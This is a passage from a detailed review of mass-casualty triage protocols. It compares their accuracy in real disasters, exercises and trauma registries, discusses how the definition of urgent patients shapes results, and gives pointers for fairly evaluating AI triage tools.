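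Hupert, Hollingsworth and Xiong built a broader model in *Is Overtriage Associated With Increased Mortality?* (2007). Each simulated casualty is either critical or not, and triage sometimes mislabels them. Those labelled critical get priority for a limited number of trauma bays, each with a staffed operating theatre. A bay becomes free again after each patient, and critically injured people become more likely to die as they wait. The treatment times and death rates come from published trauma research.

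Higher over-triage was associated with higher critical mortality in some scenarios, lower critical mortality in others, and mixed results in the rest, depending on what had raised the over-triage rate. The hypothetical tool from the first section, which gave 40 red tags and 62.5% over-triage at a scene where 20 of 100 people needed urgent care, illustrates why.

- Add 80 people with minor injuries. The tool now gives 65 red tags, of which 77% are wrong, and the same 20 urgent people face a longer queue.
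- Keep the total at 100 but make only 10 of them urgent. The tool gives about 36 red tags, of which 79% are wrong, and the queue is slightly shorter than before.

The over-triage rates are nearly equal, but one scene sends almost twice as many people to the trauma bays as the other. In every scenario Hupert and colleagues ran, the ratio of critical patients to treatment capacity affected critical mortality more than the level of over-triage did. They proposed this "critical surge to capability ratio" as a better measure of how a trauma system copes. NewYork-Presbyterian's announcement of the work, *Triage Study Challenges Notions of Emergency Medical Response to Disaster*, also notes that some over-triage is useful because it helps responders avoid missing critically injured people.

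Armstrong, Hammond and colleagues (2008), including Frykberg and Hirshberg, defended the correlation in a commentary with the same main title as the paper it answers, *Is Overtriage Associated With Increased Mortality?* (2008). They objected that real casualties do not arrive in an orderly sequence, that only a small minority of critical casualties need an operating theatre, and that the paper's model used START, which is meant for the scene and is almost irrelevant when casualties reach hospital. They also argued that the model treats triage as one decision, when hospitals sort patients again at each stage and correct earlier mistakes. They added four events from 2001 to 2007, including the Madrid and London bombings, to the original plot and concluded that over-triage is directly related to critical mortality.

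Some of these objections weaken their own case: if repeated sorting corrects errors, for example, the first error rate matters less than the plot implies. Armstrong and colleagues accept that over-triage was better tolerated in recent urban disasters than in earlier or rural ones. They also accept that the reasons are unclear, though spare capacity could be one. Hupert and colleagues accept that mortality rises in their model when more people with minor injuries arrive, but they told Armstrong and colleagues that the relationship is not linear and depends on the number of critical casualties per treatment bay.

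The two groups agree that people with minor injuries can crowd out the dying, but disagree about whether the over-triage rate measures that crowding well. Hupert and colleagues have the better argument, because the rate leaves out the number of red-tagged patients and the number of bays.

### The American College of Surgeons' targets

The 2006 edition of the College's manual for trauma centres recorded a general agreement that 25% to 50% over-triage was acceptable if it kept under-triage below 5%. The 2014 edition narrowed the over-triage range to 25% to 35% and kept the 5% limit on under-triage. Bazyar and colleagues repeat a rule of thumb of 50% over-triage and 5% under-triage, which matches the 2006 wording.

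The wording has since changed. The American College of Surgeons' *Resources for Optimal Care of the Injured Patient* (2022), as revised in July 2025, requires trauma centres to review how accurately they call out trauma teams, including their over-triage and under-triage rates, but the requirement gives no percentage. The College says its standards are criteria for verifying trauma centres, not a standard of care. The Pennsylvania Trauma Systems Foundation (2026), which accredits that state's trauma centres, still lists the 2022 edition as the most recent.

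The older percentages concerned single patients. The CDC uses "field triage" to mean deciding which hospital an ambulance should take an injured person to, and the College has published a scheme for it since 1986. Under-triage meant taking someone with major trauma to a hospital that is not a trauma centre, and over-triage meant taking someone without major trauma to a trauma centre. According to *Guidelines for Field Triage of Injured Patients*, the panel that revised the national guidelines in 2011 did not intend them for mass casualties or disasters.

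Over-triage and under-triage do different harm in a disaster than on an ordinary evening. A cyclist with bruised ribs who is over-triaged to a trauma centre normally takes up half an hour of a surgeon's time, but after a bombing may take the last free bay. A badly injured driver who is under-triaged to an ordinary hospital still sees a doctor and can move to a trauma centre, while a casualty wrongly tagged yellow at a crowded scene may see nobody for hours. A limit that balances the two errors on an ordinary evening may therefore be too loose or too strict when treatment is scarce.

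### What an acceptable error rate depends on

The cost of either error can be estimated as

extra deaths = people delayed × minutes of delay × added risk of death per minute

The invented tool from earlier gave 15 correct red tags and 25 wrong ones, and missed five people. Suppose each patient occupies a trauma bay for 30 minutes, staff treat red-tagged patients in random order, and an urgent person's risk of death rises by 0.2 percentage points a minute. These numbers are made up to show the arithmetic.

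With ten bays, the 15 urgent people with red tags wait 45 minutes on average. Without the 25 wrong tags, they would wait 10 minutes. The five urgent people who were missed wait at least two hours, until staff have treated everyone with a red tag.

| Situation | Extra deaths from wrong red tags | Extra deaths from missed people, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bays | 1.05 | 1.2 |
| 10 bays, and a doctor at the hospital door removes 20 of the wrong tags | 0.15 | 0.6 |
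| 40 bays | 0 | 0.3 |

The tool makes the same mistakes in all three rows, but they lead to about 2.3 deaths in the first row and 0.3 in the last. When bays are plentiful, a developer should lower the cut-off and accept many more wrong red tags. When there are ten bays, a lower cut-off finds more of the people the tool missed but lengthens the wait for everyone with a red tag.

The second row shows the value of re-triage. Armstrong and colleagues consider a single triage decision unreliable even when an experienced physician makes it. Removing wrong tags at the door also lets staff reach the missed people after one hour instead of two. A tool whose first tags are mediocre could therefore be acceptable if someone reliably checks them, but dangerous if staff trust the tags and skip the check.

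The harm of delay varies most between casualties. Someone with a blocked airway may die within minutes even when bays are free, while someone bleeding slowly may survive a long wait. If the five missed people were all slow bleeders whose risk of death rose by 0.05 percentage points a minute, the 1.2 deaths in the first row would fall to 0.3. Two tools that each miss 25% of urgent casualties can therefore cause very different numbers of deaths, so a tester needs to know which casualties each one missed.

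## Protocols checked after real disasters and in exercises, 2003 to 2025

Researchers can find out which casualties a protocol misses only by following disaster victims to hospital and comparing each tag with the patient's outcome. Few have done this, and the disasters they studied left few critically injured survivors. Most published accuracy figures for START come from exercises with actors or written cases, where someone decides the correct answers in advance. The two kinds of study measure different things, and their results differ greatly.

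### A rail crash in California

On 23 April 2002, a freight train and a commuter train carrying 262 people collided head-on in Orange County, where START was developed. Paramedics triaged 163 people, and Kahn and colleagues reviewed the hospital records of 148 of them, using criteria set in advance to decide each person's correct category. The correct category was red if, at the scene or within six hours of reaching hospital, the person needed treatment from a short list. The list included a chest tube, a blood transfusion, help with breathing, fluids for very low blood pressure, and most operations other than bone surgery. Other passengers who stayed in hospital for at least 24 hours were yellow, and the rest were green.

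| | Truly red | Truly yellow | Truly green | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red tag | 2 | 14 | 6 | 22 |
| Yellow tag | 0 | 9 | 59 | 68 |
| Green tag | 0 | 3 | 55 | 58 |
| Total | 2 | 26 | 120 | 148 |

The tags were right for 66 people (45%). Paramedics over-triaged 79 (53%) and under-triaged three (2%), or 11% of the 28 who were truly red or yellow. Of the 22 red tags, 20 were wrong.

Three-quarters of the over-triaged passengers were lightly hurt people with yellow tags, and their over-triage probably did little harm on the way to hospital. Yellow- and green-tagged passengers arrived at about the same time, roughly 2.3 hours after the crash, partly because two large buses took nearly all the green group together. Red tags did speed passengers up, to about 1.3 hours, but 20 of those passengers did not need the priority.

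The published specificity for red is 77%, but it leaves out the 58 people with green tags. Counting them raises the figure to 86%, because of the 146 people who were not truly red, paramedics correctly kept 126 out of the red group.

Kahn and colleagues judged the under-triage acceptable. Both truly red passengers had red tags, which gives a sensitivity of 100%, but with only two people the true figure could be as low as 16%. To show with 95% confidence that a protocol misses fewer than 5% of truly red casualties, a study would have to identify every one of about 59 such casualties, or the number from about 30 crashes like this one. One of the two passengers died on arrival at hospital and the other about six weeks later, so the crash gives no example of a red tag helping to save a critically injured passenger.

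The evidence on the green group is better. The three under-triaged passengers had a chipped vertebra, a spinal cord injury that still allowed walking, and a concussion with a broken rib. None needed intensive treatment. A search of US death records found no further deaths among the known victims in the next 30 days.

The errors came partly from START and partly from how people used it, and Kahn and colleagues could not separate the two. START tags casualties who can walk green, but of the seven passengers described in hospital and ambulance records as walking at the scene, six had yellow tags and one had a red tag. Another 22 passengers with minor injuries had yellow or red tags after rescuers placed them on backboards and treated them as unable to walk. Some conscious passengers got red tags because they could not remember the crash, although START's only test of mental status is whether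 a casualty can follow a command. Software that applied START's rules exactly would have avoided the first and last errors, but it would have repeated the backboard error if its input recorded those passengers as unable to walk.

The paramedics had favourable conditions. By coincidence, a county-wide mass casualty drill was due to start less than two miles away about an hour after the crash, and many volunteers and ambulance staff had already gathered. Less prepared crews might do worse.

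### London and Hualien

Challen and Walter (2013) applied START, the Triage Sieve and CareFlight to the recorded data of 208 victims of the London bombings of July 2005, whereas the rail crash study scored the tags that paramedics gave. All three protocols performed identically, according to Wisnesky and colleagues. The highest category contained 50% of the critically injured, with a specificity of 100%. The two highest categories together contained 75%, with a specificity of 99%.

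The responders in London had instead over-triaged heavily, as described earlier. Even the helicopter medical service had an over-triage rate of 33% at Aldgate and King's Cross, according to the news service HealthDay. On paper, the protocols prioritised almost nobody unnecessarily but missed half of the critically injured. One likely reason is that a medic at the scene can see a mangled leg or a burnt face, while these protocols use only the ability to walk and a few vital signs. A severely injured casualty can still have normal vital signs in the first half hour.

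The 50% sensitivity is also uncertain. The count behind the over-triage figures includes only 20 critically injured people in the city. If Challen and Walter used a similar definition, the protocols found at most ten of the 20, and the true sensitivity could be between about 27% and 73%. Bhalla, Frey and colleagues (2015) report in *Simple Triage Algorithm and Rapid Treatment and Sort, Assess, Lifesaving, Interventions, Treatment* that gaps in the records also hindered the work. A protocol that relies on breathing rate cannot flag a casualty whose breathing rate nobody recorded, so missing data may explain some of the misses.

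An earthquake struck Hualien, Taiwan, just before midnight on 6 February 2018 and killed 17 people. Nurses at a large hospital sorted the arrivals with the Taiwan Triage and Acuity Scale, which is computer-assisted and has five levels. In *Comparison between simple triage and rapid treatment and Taiwan Triage and Acuity*, Lin, Niu and colleagues (2020) later had two clinicians who did not know the nurses' ratings apply START to the records of 105 patients.

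START would have tagged 79 patients green, 21 yellow, one red and four black. The main test was whether the emergency department sent the patient home, which it did for 85 of them. The other 20 stayed for observation, were admitted or died there. START would have tagged nine of those 20 green, while the hospital scale had put 11 of them in its three less urgent levels. START gave more false alarms among the patients who went home, placing 15 above green, while the hospital scale put eight in its two most urgent levels. Lin and colleagues concluded that the two were about equally accurate and that hospitals could use START after an earthquake.

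This is weak evidence about urgency. The nine green-tagged patients whom the hospital kept went to an ordinary ward or stayed for observation, so none was clearly a dangerous miss. Both scales predicted death almost perfectly, but all four people who died had arrived in cardiac arrest. START put only one person in its red category, so the study cannot show how well START finds the people it is mainly meant to find.

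Speed is a better argument for START here. Lin and colleagues cite an exercise in which nurses took 33 seconds per patient with START and 138 seconds with the Canadian scale, from which Taiwan's derives. At those speeds, one nurse would need about an hour to sort 105 patients with START and about four hours with the Canadian scale.

Lin and colleagues also advise hospitals to treat START's black group first. At a scene with four medics, responders pass over black-tagged patients, but an emergency department with staff to spare can attempt resuscitation. One of the four black-tagged patients in Hualien lived long enough to reach intensive care.

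### What counts as truly immediate

Bhalla and colleagues compared START with SALT on 100 trauma patients who came to a hospital in Akron, Ohio, from January 2013. Most had been in road crashes or had fallen. The researchers used the ambulance and arrival notes to work out the category each protocol would have given, and compared these with the patient's later treatment. START was right for 55 patients, over-triaged 12 and under-triaged 33. SALT was right for 65, over-triaged 5 and under-triaged 30.

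Seven of SALT's ten extra correct answers were for people with minor injuries, and only two were for people who were truly red. Of the 29 truly red patients, START found only four and SALT only six.

At the rail crash, START users over-triaged heavily but missed no truly red passengers, while in Akron START missed 25 of 29 truly red patients. Much of the difference comes from the definition of red. In Akron, Bhalla and colleagues counted a patient as truly red if they had surgery, a transfusion, a chest tube or a procedure on a blood vessel within 12 hours. START tags a pedestrian yellow if she cannot walk because of a broken thigh but has normal vital signs. If surgeons repair the bone ten hours after she arrives, she was truly red by the Akron definition and START under-triaged her, but by the rail crash definition she was truly yellow and START was right.

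Lerner and colleagues built their criterion standard to end this kind of disagreement. *A Consensus-based Gold Standard for the Evaluation of Mass Casualty Triage Systems* describes how the lead investigators found experts through their own contacts and then through those experts' contacts. They interviewed panellists separately, without showing them each other's answers, until the same themes kept recurring. In the early voting rounds panellists could add, remove or change criteria, and in the later rounds the team revised the wording until at least 80% agreed. Separate interviews stopped a senior figure from leading the others, but experts who know the same investigators may still share assumptions.

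The standard defines immediate casualties by the time-critical treatment they receive. Malik and colleagues, who applied it to injured British children, list eight criteria and leave out those for chemical and radiological injuries:

- a breathing tube or similar airway procedure, before hospital or within four hours of arrival
- uncontrolled bleeding on arrival
- surgery on the head, neck or torso within four hours, to treat the brain or a blood vessel or to stop bleeding
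- surgery within four hours to save a limb that has no pulse below the injury
- a chest tube within two hours
- drugs to raise blood pressure within two hours
- cardiac arrest that needs resuscitation on the way to hospital or within four hours of arrival
- a cut through burnt skin to relieve pressure, within two hours

The three definitions differ most on two common treatments.

| | Kahn and colleagues | Bhalla and colleagues | Lerner's standard |
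|---|---|---|---|
| Time limit after arrival | 6 hours | 12 hours | 2 or 4 hours, depending on the treatment |
| Breathing tube | Counts as red | Not on the list | Counts as red |
| Repair of a broken leg | Does not count | Counts as surgery | Counts only to save a limb without a pulse |

Airway procedures were the most common of the eight criteria among the British children, so a definition without them leaves out many of the sickest patients. A definition that counts bone repair includes many people who could safely have waited. Of the three definitions, Lerner's comes closest to identifying the patients red tags are meant for.

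A protocol's results can vary widely with the standard used to judge it. Tiyawat, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative Analysis of META and SALT Disaster Triage in an Adult Trauma*, applied SALT to the records of 3,097 American trauma patients. SALT identified 68.6% of the immediate patients by Lerner's criteria, but 94.9% by a score based on consciousness, breathing rate and blood pressure. SALT checks similar signs, so it was bound to agree more closely with that score. Developers can inflate an AI tool's results in the same way if they train it on vital signs and then test it against a score calculated from vital signs.

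Lerner's standard also depends on how well the hospital coped. If a woman with a torn spleen needs an operation within four hours but waits nine because the theatres are full, she no longer meets the surgery criterion. Unless she meets another criterion, a yellow tag would count as correct. This mattered little in Orange County, where 13 hospitals shared the passengers, but the standard could fail at the most overwhelmed hospitals, where good triage matters most.

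### How well people apply START

Most research tests only whether people who use START reach the expected category. In *METASTART*, Franc, Kirkland and colleagues (2021) found 32 such studies, 24 of which gave enough data to pool into an overall figure. On average, users put 73% of casualties in the correct category, over-triaged 14% and under-triaged 10%. These figures do not add up to 100% because only 18 studies reported over-triage and under-triage.

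Users correctly identified 80% of red casualties and under-triaged the other 20%, since no category is more urgent than red. They correctly identified 87% of green casualties and 85% of black, but only 66% of yellow.

Accuracy in single studies ranged from 27% to 99%. This spread matters more than the average, because a fire department that adopts START could see results far outside the 95% confidence interval of 67% to 78% that Franc and colleagues calculated for the average. Part of the variation comes from the users. In the German airport exercise described earlier, fire brigade paramedics mistagged 12% of casualties and paramedics from other services mistagged 39%, though the numbers were small. Crews found in a master's thesis, which combined 36 real victims with 113 actors, that training just before the task raised accuracy from 42% to 73%.

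Measured accuracy also depends on the type of test. In an Italian trial, volunteers with no medical profession sorted 30 written casualties. Those given a brief lesson in START got 94% right, against 60% for those without it. The paramedics at the rail crash got 45% right. This gap probably reflects the difference between the tests rather than greater skill among the volunteers. The volunteers had clear descriptions, no injured people in front of them, and only START's rules to follow. The paramedics' tags had to match what hospitals did over the following day, which START cannot fully predict.

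Franc and colleagues make the same point about the whole literature. Most of the studies used simulated patients, and almost none named a reference standard other than expert opinion. The 73% therefore mainly measures how consistently people apply START, and is much weaker evidence of whether START finds the people who need treatment. Comparisons on large trauma databases test this more directly, though not under disaster conditions.

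Franc and colleagues nevertheless concluded that START is not accurate enough to rely on and urgently called for something better. They cite accuracy of 52% to 79% for SALT, 39% to 94% for CareFlight and 16% to 90% for the Triage Sieve. These ranges overlap too much to justify preferring another protocol, but they do suggest that people make many mistakes with any of them. Testers of language models later adopted the 73% as a human score to beat, but a model that scores 80% on written cases has not been shown to outperform a paramedic at a crash.

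The studies behind the average are also reported in little detail. Wisnesky and colleagues, who reviewed the same 32, counted 3,706 people doing triage on 2,950 victims, most of them simulated. Twenty-five studies do not make clear whether the participants had ever taken part in a real or simulated disaster. Only five studies were randomised trials, and Franc and colleagues could not establish how any of them had assigned people to groups. Six studies acknowledged no limitations.

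Giving responders software did not clearly help. In a drill with 100 victims, responders with paper tags were right 74% of the time, those with START built into a handheld computer 72%, and those with an electronic tag 68%, but these differences could be due to chance. This result only partly fits the rail crash, where some errors came from departing from the rules, which software can enforce. Software cannot help if the responder enters the wrong observation.

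Later reviews have not strengthened this evidence. Shaltout, Elbadri and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Timeliness of Prehospital Global Triage System Protocols in Mass Disasters*, reviewed earlier reviews and included only four. One covers disaster protocols, and the others cover the accuracy of emergency nurses, AI in triage, and portable ultrasound. They list 85 full reports and 79 exclusions, which would leave six reviews, not four. They also rate the ultrasound review as having a low risk of bias in the text but a high risk in the table.

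Errors also pass from one review to the next. Bazyar and colleagues, whose review is the only one of the four on disaster protocols, give START's sensitivity and specificity at the rail crash as 90%, but that was the target Kahn and colleagues set beforehand, and no category reached it on both measures. Shaltout and colleagues credit Bazyar and colleagues with showing that structured protocols greatly reduce errors compared with improvised decisions, but Bazyar and colleagues had compared protocols with each other and found their performance unsatisfactory. Shaltout and colleagues also state that AI significantly improves the speed and precision of triage, but they base this on the AI and ultrasound reviews, not on any new test at a disaster.

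### Whether crews use protocols at all

Military responders often do not try to follow a triage protocol, though all these studies assume that responders at a real disaster will. Rush, Lauria and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Triage in Military Mass Casualty Response*, surveyed medical first responders about 29 military events. Nobody had used a triage algorithm or coloured tags, and responders had used formal categories in only one event. Most had sorted people into three groups, such as urgent, non-urgent and dead. *Triage in Action*, a wider review of military practice, reports that responders did not use coloured tags or five-category algorithms in 93% of the events it covered. The review supports replacing these tools with two quick passes through the casualties, guided by principles and clinical judgement.

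Combat is an extreme case, and the survey relied on what responders remembered. Civilian crews do use tags, at least sometimes. The California paramedics applied START as their normal procedure, and hospitals found tags in the records. In London, Challen and Walter found tags from more than one manufacturer, which suggested to them that some responders had brought their own. A receiving hospital therefore cannot assume that every tag came from the same system.

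Many casualties are never triaged with a protocol because they reach hospital by themselves. *Mass Casualty Trauma Triage*, a US guidance document, advises community hospitals to prepare for critically injured people who arrive without an ambulance. Lin and colleagues report that a large share of earthquake victims reach hospital without having been triaged at the scene.

Responders may also be unable to reach the casualties. A public inquiry into the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing found that only three paramedics had entered the room where the bomb exploded. With so few medics, a protocol's accuracy matters less than whether anyone reaches the casualties and stops their bleeding. Sensors that find casualties before medics arrive could therefore help, although people would still have to treat them.

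These findings change what a fair comparison for an AI system would be. The system has to do better than what trained crews at the scene would have done without it, whether that was following START under pressure or sorting people into three groups by eye. A score against START's four categories does not show whether the system does better than sorting by eye.

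## Protocols compared on trauma records and redesigned, 2001 to 2026

Trauma registries cover far more badly injured patients than any disaster researchers have followed up, and they record the treatment each patient received. Researchers have tested triage protocols on these records since 2001. In a British comparison of ten protocols, most missed about half or more of the adults who needed urgent treatment. NHS England and the US military have since moved to simpler methods, which are faster, but researchers can barely test them on trauma records.

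### Running a protocol on old records

Researchers write the protocol as code, which tags each patient from the first vital signs recorded. They then check the patient's treatment and usually count the patient as truly red if it included a life-saving intervention (LSI) within a time limit. Suppose an ambulance crew records that a motorcyclist cannot walk, is breathing 26 times a minute, has a heart rate of 115 and a good wrist pulse, and can obey commands. START tags him yellow. If doctors put in a chest tube an hour after he reaches hospital, he counts as truly red, so START's tag was too low.

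No medic applies the rules, so the method separates a protocol's faults from its users' mistakes, which the rail crash study could not do. But hospital records rarely contain exactly the information a protocol needs. In *The BCD Triage Sieve outperforms all existing major incident triage tools*, Malik, Chernbumroong and colleagues (2021) had to assume that anyone with a systolic blood pressure of 90 or more had a wrist pulse. They also assumed that none of their patients could walk, because the UK registry includes only people who stay in hospital for more than three days, enter intensive care or die there. They left SALT out because code cannot judge whether a casualty is likely to survive.

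Garner, Lee and colleagues made an early comparison of triage protocols on trauma records in *Comparative analysis of multiple-casualty incident triage algorithms* (2001). They studied 1,144 consecutive adults brought by ambulance to two trauma centres, and defined severe injury by the hospital resources patients needed. Bazyar and colleagues report the results.

| Protocol | Sensitivity | Specificity |
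|---|---|---|
| START (capillary refill) | 85% | 86% |
| START (wrist pulse) | 84% | 91% |
| CareFlight | 82% | 96% |
| Triage Sieve (capillary refill) | 45% | 89% |
| Triage Sieve (heart rate) | 45% | 88% |

START and CareFlight identified almost the same share of severely injured patients, and the small gap could easily be due to chance. The difference in specificity matters more. The published margins of error imply that roughly 130 patients were severely injured. On that estimate, START produced about 250 red tags, more than half of them wrong, while CareFlight produced about 150, just over a quarter of them wrong.

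Garner worked for CareFlight, the Australian medical retrieval service the protocol is named after, and Schultz, another of the researchers, had helped write the wrist-pulse version of START. Applying the protocols with code leaves little room for favouritism, but researchers still choose the definition of severe injury, and the protocols' measured performance depends on that choice.

### The Modified Physiological Triage Tool

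The Triage Sieve's poor result mattered in Britain, where ambulance crews and the armed forces both used versions of it. Vassallo and colleagues built a replacement, the Modified Physiological Triage Tool (MPTT), from data instead of expert opinion. They applied logistic regression, which estimates how strongly each sign predicts an outcome, to the records of military casualties. Under the MPTT, a casualty who cannot walk gets a red tag if they breathe fewer than 12 or at least 22 times a minute, have a heart rate of at least 100, or score below 14 on the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness that runs from 3 to 15.

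Vassallo, Smith and Wallis (2017), in *Major incident triage and the implementation of a new triage tool*, then simplified the MPTT into the MPTT-24. They raised the breathing rate limit from 22 to 24, because a medic who counts breaths for 15 seconds and multiplies by four can never get exactly 22. They also replaced the coma score with a check on whether the casualty responds to a voice. They estimated that these changes could save up to 15 seconds per casualty, or five minutes over 20 casualties. They tested both versions and the existing military Sieve on 3,654 military casualties, 48% of them truly red, and on 127,233 patients in the UK civilian registry, 19.5% of them truly red.

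| Protocol | Military: sensitivity | Military: specificity | Military: wrong red tags | Civilian: sensitivity | Civilian: specificity | Civilian: wrong red tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military Sieve | 43% | 94% | 14% | 28% | 94% | 47% |
| MPTT | 70% | 65% | 35% | 58% | 72% | 67% |
| MPTT-24 | 67% | 70% | 33% | 54% | 75% | 66% |

The MPTT found far more of the truly red casualties than the Sieve, but much of that gain comes from looser limits. On the military records, it also gave more wrong red tags, and the average of sensitivity and specificity was about 68% for all three protocols, so it separated urgent from non-urgent casualties no better than the others. On the civilian records, the MPTT did slightly better, at 65% against 61%. The civilian test is fairer because the rule came from military data.

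About a third of the MPTT-24's red tags were wrong among soldiers and two-thirds among civilians, because a smaller share of the civilians were truly urgent. Its specificity was a little higher among civilians. If only 10% of patients were truly urgent, as in an average disaster, the civilian figures imply that about 81% of red tags would be wrong. Vassallo and colleagues note that the civilian rate of 66% is close to the rate in London in 2005, but they doubt that a rural area or a less developed health system could cope with it for long.

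### Ten protocols on the UK registry

Malik and colleagues applied ten protocols to the records of 195,709 adults treated in hospitals in England and Wales between 2008 and 2017. They used Lerner's criteria to define truly red patients, and 22,144 (11.3%) qualified. The Battlefield Casualty Drills (BCD) Triage Sieve, which British soldiers use when they face several casualties, had the highest sensitivity. The ambulance services had their own version, the National Ambulance Resilience Unit (NARU) Triage Sieve.

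| Protocol | Age 16–64: sensitivity | Age 16–64: wrong red tags | Age 65+: sensitivity | Age 65+: wrong red tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCD Sieve | 70% | 71% | 57% | 88% |
| START (wrist pulse) | 57% | 49% | 49% | 78% |
| START (capillary refill) | 54% | 46% | 46% | 77% |
| MPTT | 50% | 80% | 45% | 92% |
| MPTT-24 | 48% | 79% | 43% | 91% |
| NARU Sieve | 45% | 56% | 33% | 83% |
| CareFlight | 43% | 45% | 34% | 75% |

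Malik and colleagues recommended that the BCD Sieve replace the NARU Sieve. The published rates imply that about 17 of every 100 younger adults in the registry were truly red. The NARU Sieve identifies seven or eight of them and gives about ten wrong red tags, while the BCD Sieve identifies 12 and gives about 29 wrong ones. A city with spare operating theatres should accept the extra wrong tags, but a town with one hospital might lose more people in the longer queue than it saves by identifying more red casualties. The wrist-pulse version of START had the highest average of sensitivity and specificity (73%, against 68% for the BCD Sieve), so the title's claim that the BCD Sieve performs best holds only for readers who care most about missed casualties.

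The BCD Sieve found 70% of the truly red patients and the MPTT-24 found only 48%, although the two protocols are nearly identical in Malik and colleagues' summary. Both check for severe bleeding, walking, breathing and response to voice, and both tag a casualty red for fewer than 12 or more than 23 breaths a minute. The only difference is that the MPTT-24 also tags a casualty red for a heart rate of exactly 100, which should make it slightly more sensitive. Malik and colleagues do not explain the gap. A likely cause is how their code handled patients who already had a breathing tube at the scene, whom they assumed to be unable to breathe. If the code tagged those patients red under the BCD Sieve and dead under the MPTT-24, the gap would follow. The mortality figures fit this explanation, because the BCD Sieve's red tags covered 85% of the younger adults who died and the MPTT-24's covered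 only 33%.

A coding decision may therefore have changed sensitivity by 22 points, which is more than the difference between most of the protocols. A developer who wants to show that an AI system outperforms "the MPTT-24" or "the BCD Sieve" needs to publish the code for both the protocol and the system.

Protocol rankings also change between datasets. CareFlight identified 82% of the severely injured in Australia and 43% of truly red younger adults in Britain, where it did no better than the NARU Sieve. START identified 85% in Australia, 54% in Britain and only four of 29 truly red patients in Akron. These studies used different patients and definitions of red. Malik and colleagues again found the BCD Sieve best at identifying injured children who needed urgent intervention, but they used the same registry.

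Every protocol performed poorly on older people, who made up just over half the sample. Only the BCD Sieve identified more than half of the older patients who were truly red. Malik and colleagues suggest that ageing, chronic illness and the number of medicines people take may be responsible. A woman of 80 on a drug that slows the heart may bleed heavily without her pulse reaching 100, and in someone with lifelong high blood pressure, the pressure can drop dangerously and still read as normal.

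One simple remedy is to move older people up a triage category. Suda and colleagues summarise an American study of 530,695 trauma patients that changed START's green tags to yellow for everyone over 60, or for everyone over 75. The probability that START ranked a patient who died above one who survived rose from 84.6% to 85.5% with the cutoff at 60, and to 85.8% with the cutoff at 75. The gain is small, and it concerns deaths in ordinary trauma care, not the need for urgent treatment in a disaster.

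The registries also cannot be used to test the rule that sorts most casualties at a real scene, which is that anyone who can walk goes to the green group. Malik and colleagues assumed that nobody could walk, so their figures don't show how many seriously hurt people a protocol would have sent to that group. They cite a Dutch study of an air crash with 135 casualties, in which 17% of those who could walk had serious injuries.

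### The weaknesses of treatment received as a standard

Judging urgency by the LSIs that patients received has clear advantages over an injury score. Of the 62,402 patients in the UK registry whose Injury Severity Score was above 15, only 24% were truly red by Lerner's criteria, and about a third of the truly red patients scored 15 or lower. The criteria do pick out a sicker group, since 52% of truly red patients entered intensive care, against 5% of yellow ones. But some of the criteria's weaknesses favour one protocol over another.

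Whether a patient counts as truly red depends partly on the doctors, who differ in when they intervene. An airway procedure qualified 85% of the truly red patients. One hospital might give a drunk man with a head injury a breathing tube so that staff can scan his brain safely, while another might simply watch him, and he would be truly red only at the first. The count also depends on which interventions are on the list. Vassallo and colleagues used a different expert list on the same UK registry and counted 19.5% of patients as truly red, against 11.3% for Malik and colleagues.

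The registry misses most people who died without treatment, because it excludes anyone who died before reaching hospital, and Malik and colleagues accept that most trauma deaths happen before hospital. Among those who reached hospital, 8,618 of the 13,601 deaths (63%) were in the yellow group, three times as many as in the red group. Many were probably old people who died of complications days later and whom faster treatment would not have saved. But the group may also include people whose operations came too late to count under Lerner's time limits.

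Successful first aid can hide urgency in the same way. If a bystander's tourniquet stops the bleeding from a man's leg, he no longer meets Lerner's criterion of uncontrolled bleeding on arrival, and unless he meets another criterion, he is not classed as red. The registry does not record severe external bleeding at the scene either, so Malik and colleagues had to skip that step in the three protocols that include it, and those protocols got no credit for detecting such bleeding.

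The vital signs used to test protocols are often recorded late. Vassallo and colleagues used the first signs recorded in hospital because complete prehospital signs existed for only 17% of military cases and 37% of civilian ones. A protocol can sort patients more easily from signs taken an hour after injury than from those a medic sees at five minutes. Vassallo and colleagues found almost identical medians for the prehospital and hospital signs, which is reassuring about the average patient but not about those who deteriorate on the way. Malik and colleagues used prehospital signs and excluded only 9% of patients for incomplete records. That is hard to reconcile with Vassallo and colleagues finding complete signs for only 37% of civilian cases, even if crews kept better records in later years.

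Lastly, the patients had ordinary injuries. Of the 195,709, 58% had fallen from less than two metres, 440 had been shot, and 142 had blast injuries. Medics treated them one at a time, with a hospital ready to receive them. The registry also leaves out most people with minor injuries. The *Major Trauma Triage Study (MATTS)* avoided this by taking consecutive injured patients from the ambulance services of four English regions and matching them to the national trauma database. Only 3.1% had a serious injury by its consensus definition. The study was about which hospital to choose for individual patients, so its results do not carry over to disasters, but researchers could use the same design for disaster protocols.

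The same objections apply to rules that computers learn from these registries, such as those in *Triage in major incidents*, because the computer learns to predict what doctors did.

### Ten Second Triage

Analysts of the 2015 Paris attacks found that responders tended to under-triage people with penetrating wounds to the trunk and over-triage people with bleeding that pressure could stop. Vital signs are a poor guide to either injury in the first minutes, and measuring them delays applying a tourniquet. British inquests also raised the concern that protocols label people dead as soon as responders find they are not breathing, even though they might still be revived.

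An NHS England working group responded with Ten Second Triage, a tool for police officers and firefighters as well as ambulance crews. It requires no measurements, not even a wrist pulse check. People who can walk go into the least urgent group. The responder stops any severe bleeding and tags that casualty red. Casualties who can talk are yellow, unless they have a penetrating wound to the trunk, which makes them red. Those who are breathing but cannot talk are red, and the responder opens their airway. A casualty who is not breathing is labelled "not breathing" rather than "dead".

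Ambulance crews follow up with the NHS Major Incident Triage Tool, published in 2023, which relies on vital signs like the protocols in the registry studies. Unlike Ten Second Triage, it also prompts rescue breaths for a child who is not breathing.

Park, Vassallo and colleagues (2026), in *The Ten Second Triage Tool*, tested both in a staged incident with 33 actors and four manikins. Eleven of the 37 casualties needed a total of 14 life-saving interventions, such as a tourniquet or wound packing. Responders entered in teams of ten, each with a leader, and the researchers timed them over eight runs.

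| | Major Incident Triage Tool alone (1 run) | Ten Second Triage (7 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Time to tag all 37 casualties | 1,500 seconds | 377 seconds on average |
| Time until the last of the 11 had been treated | 1,377 seconds | 294 seconds on average |
| Correct tags | 73% | 80% |

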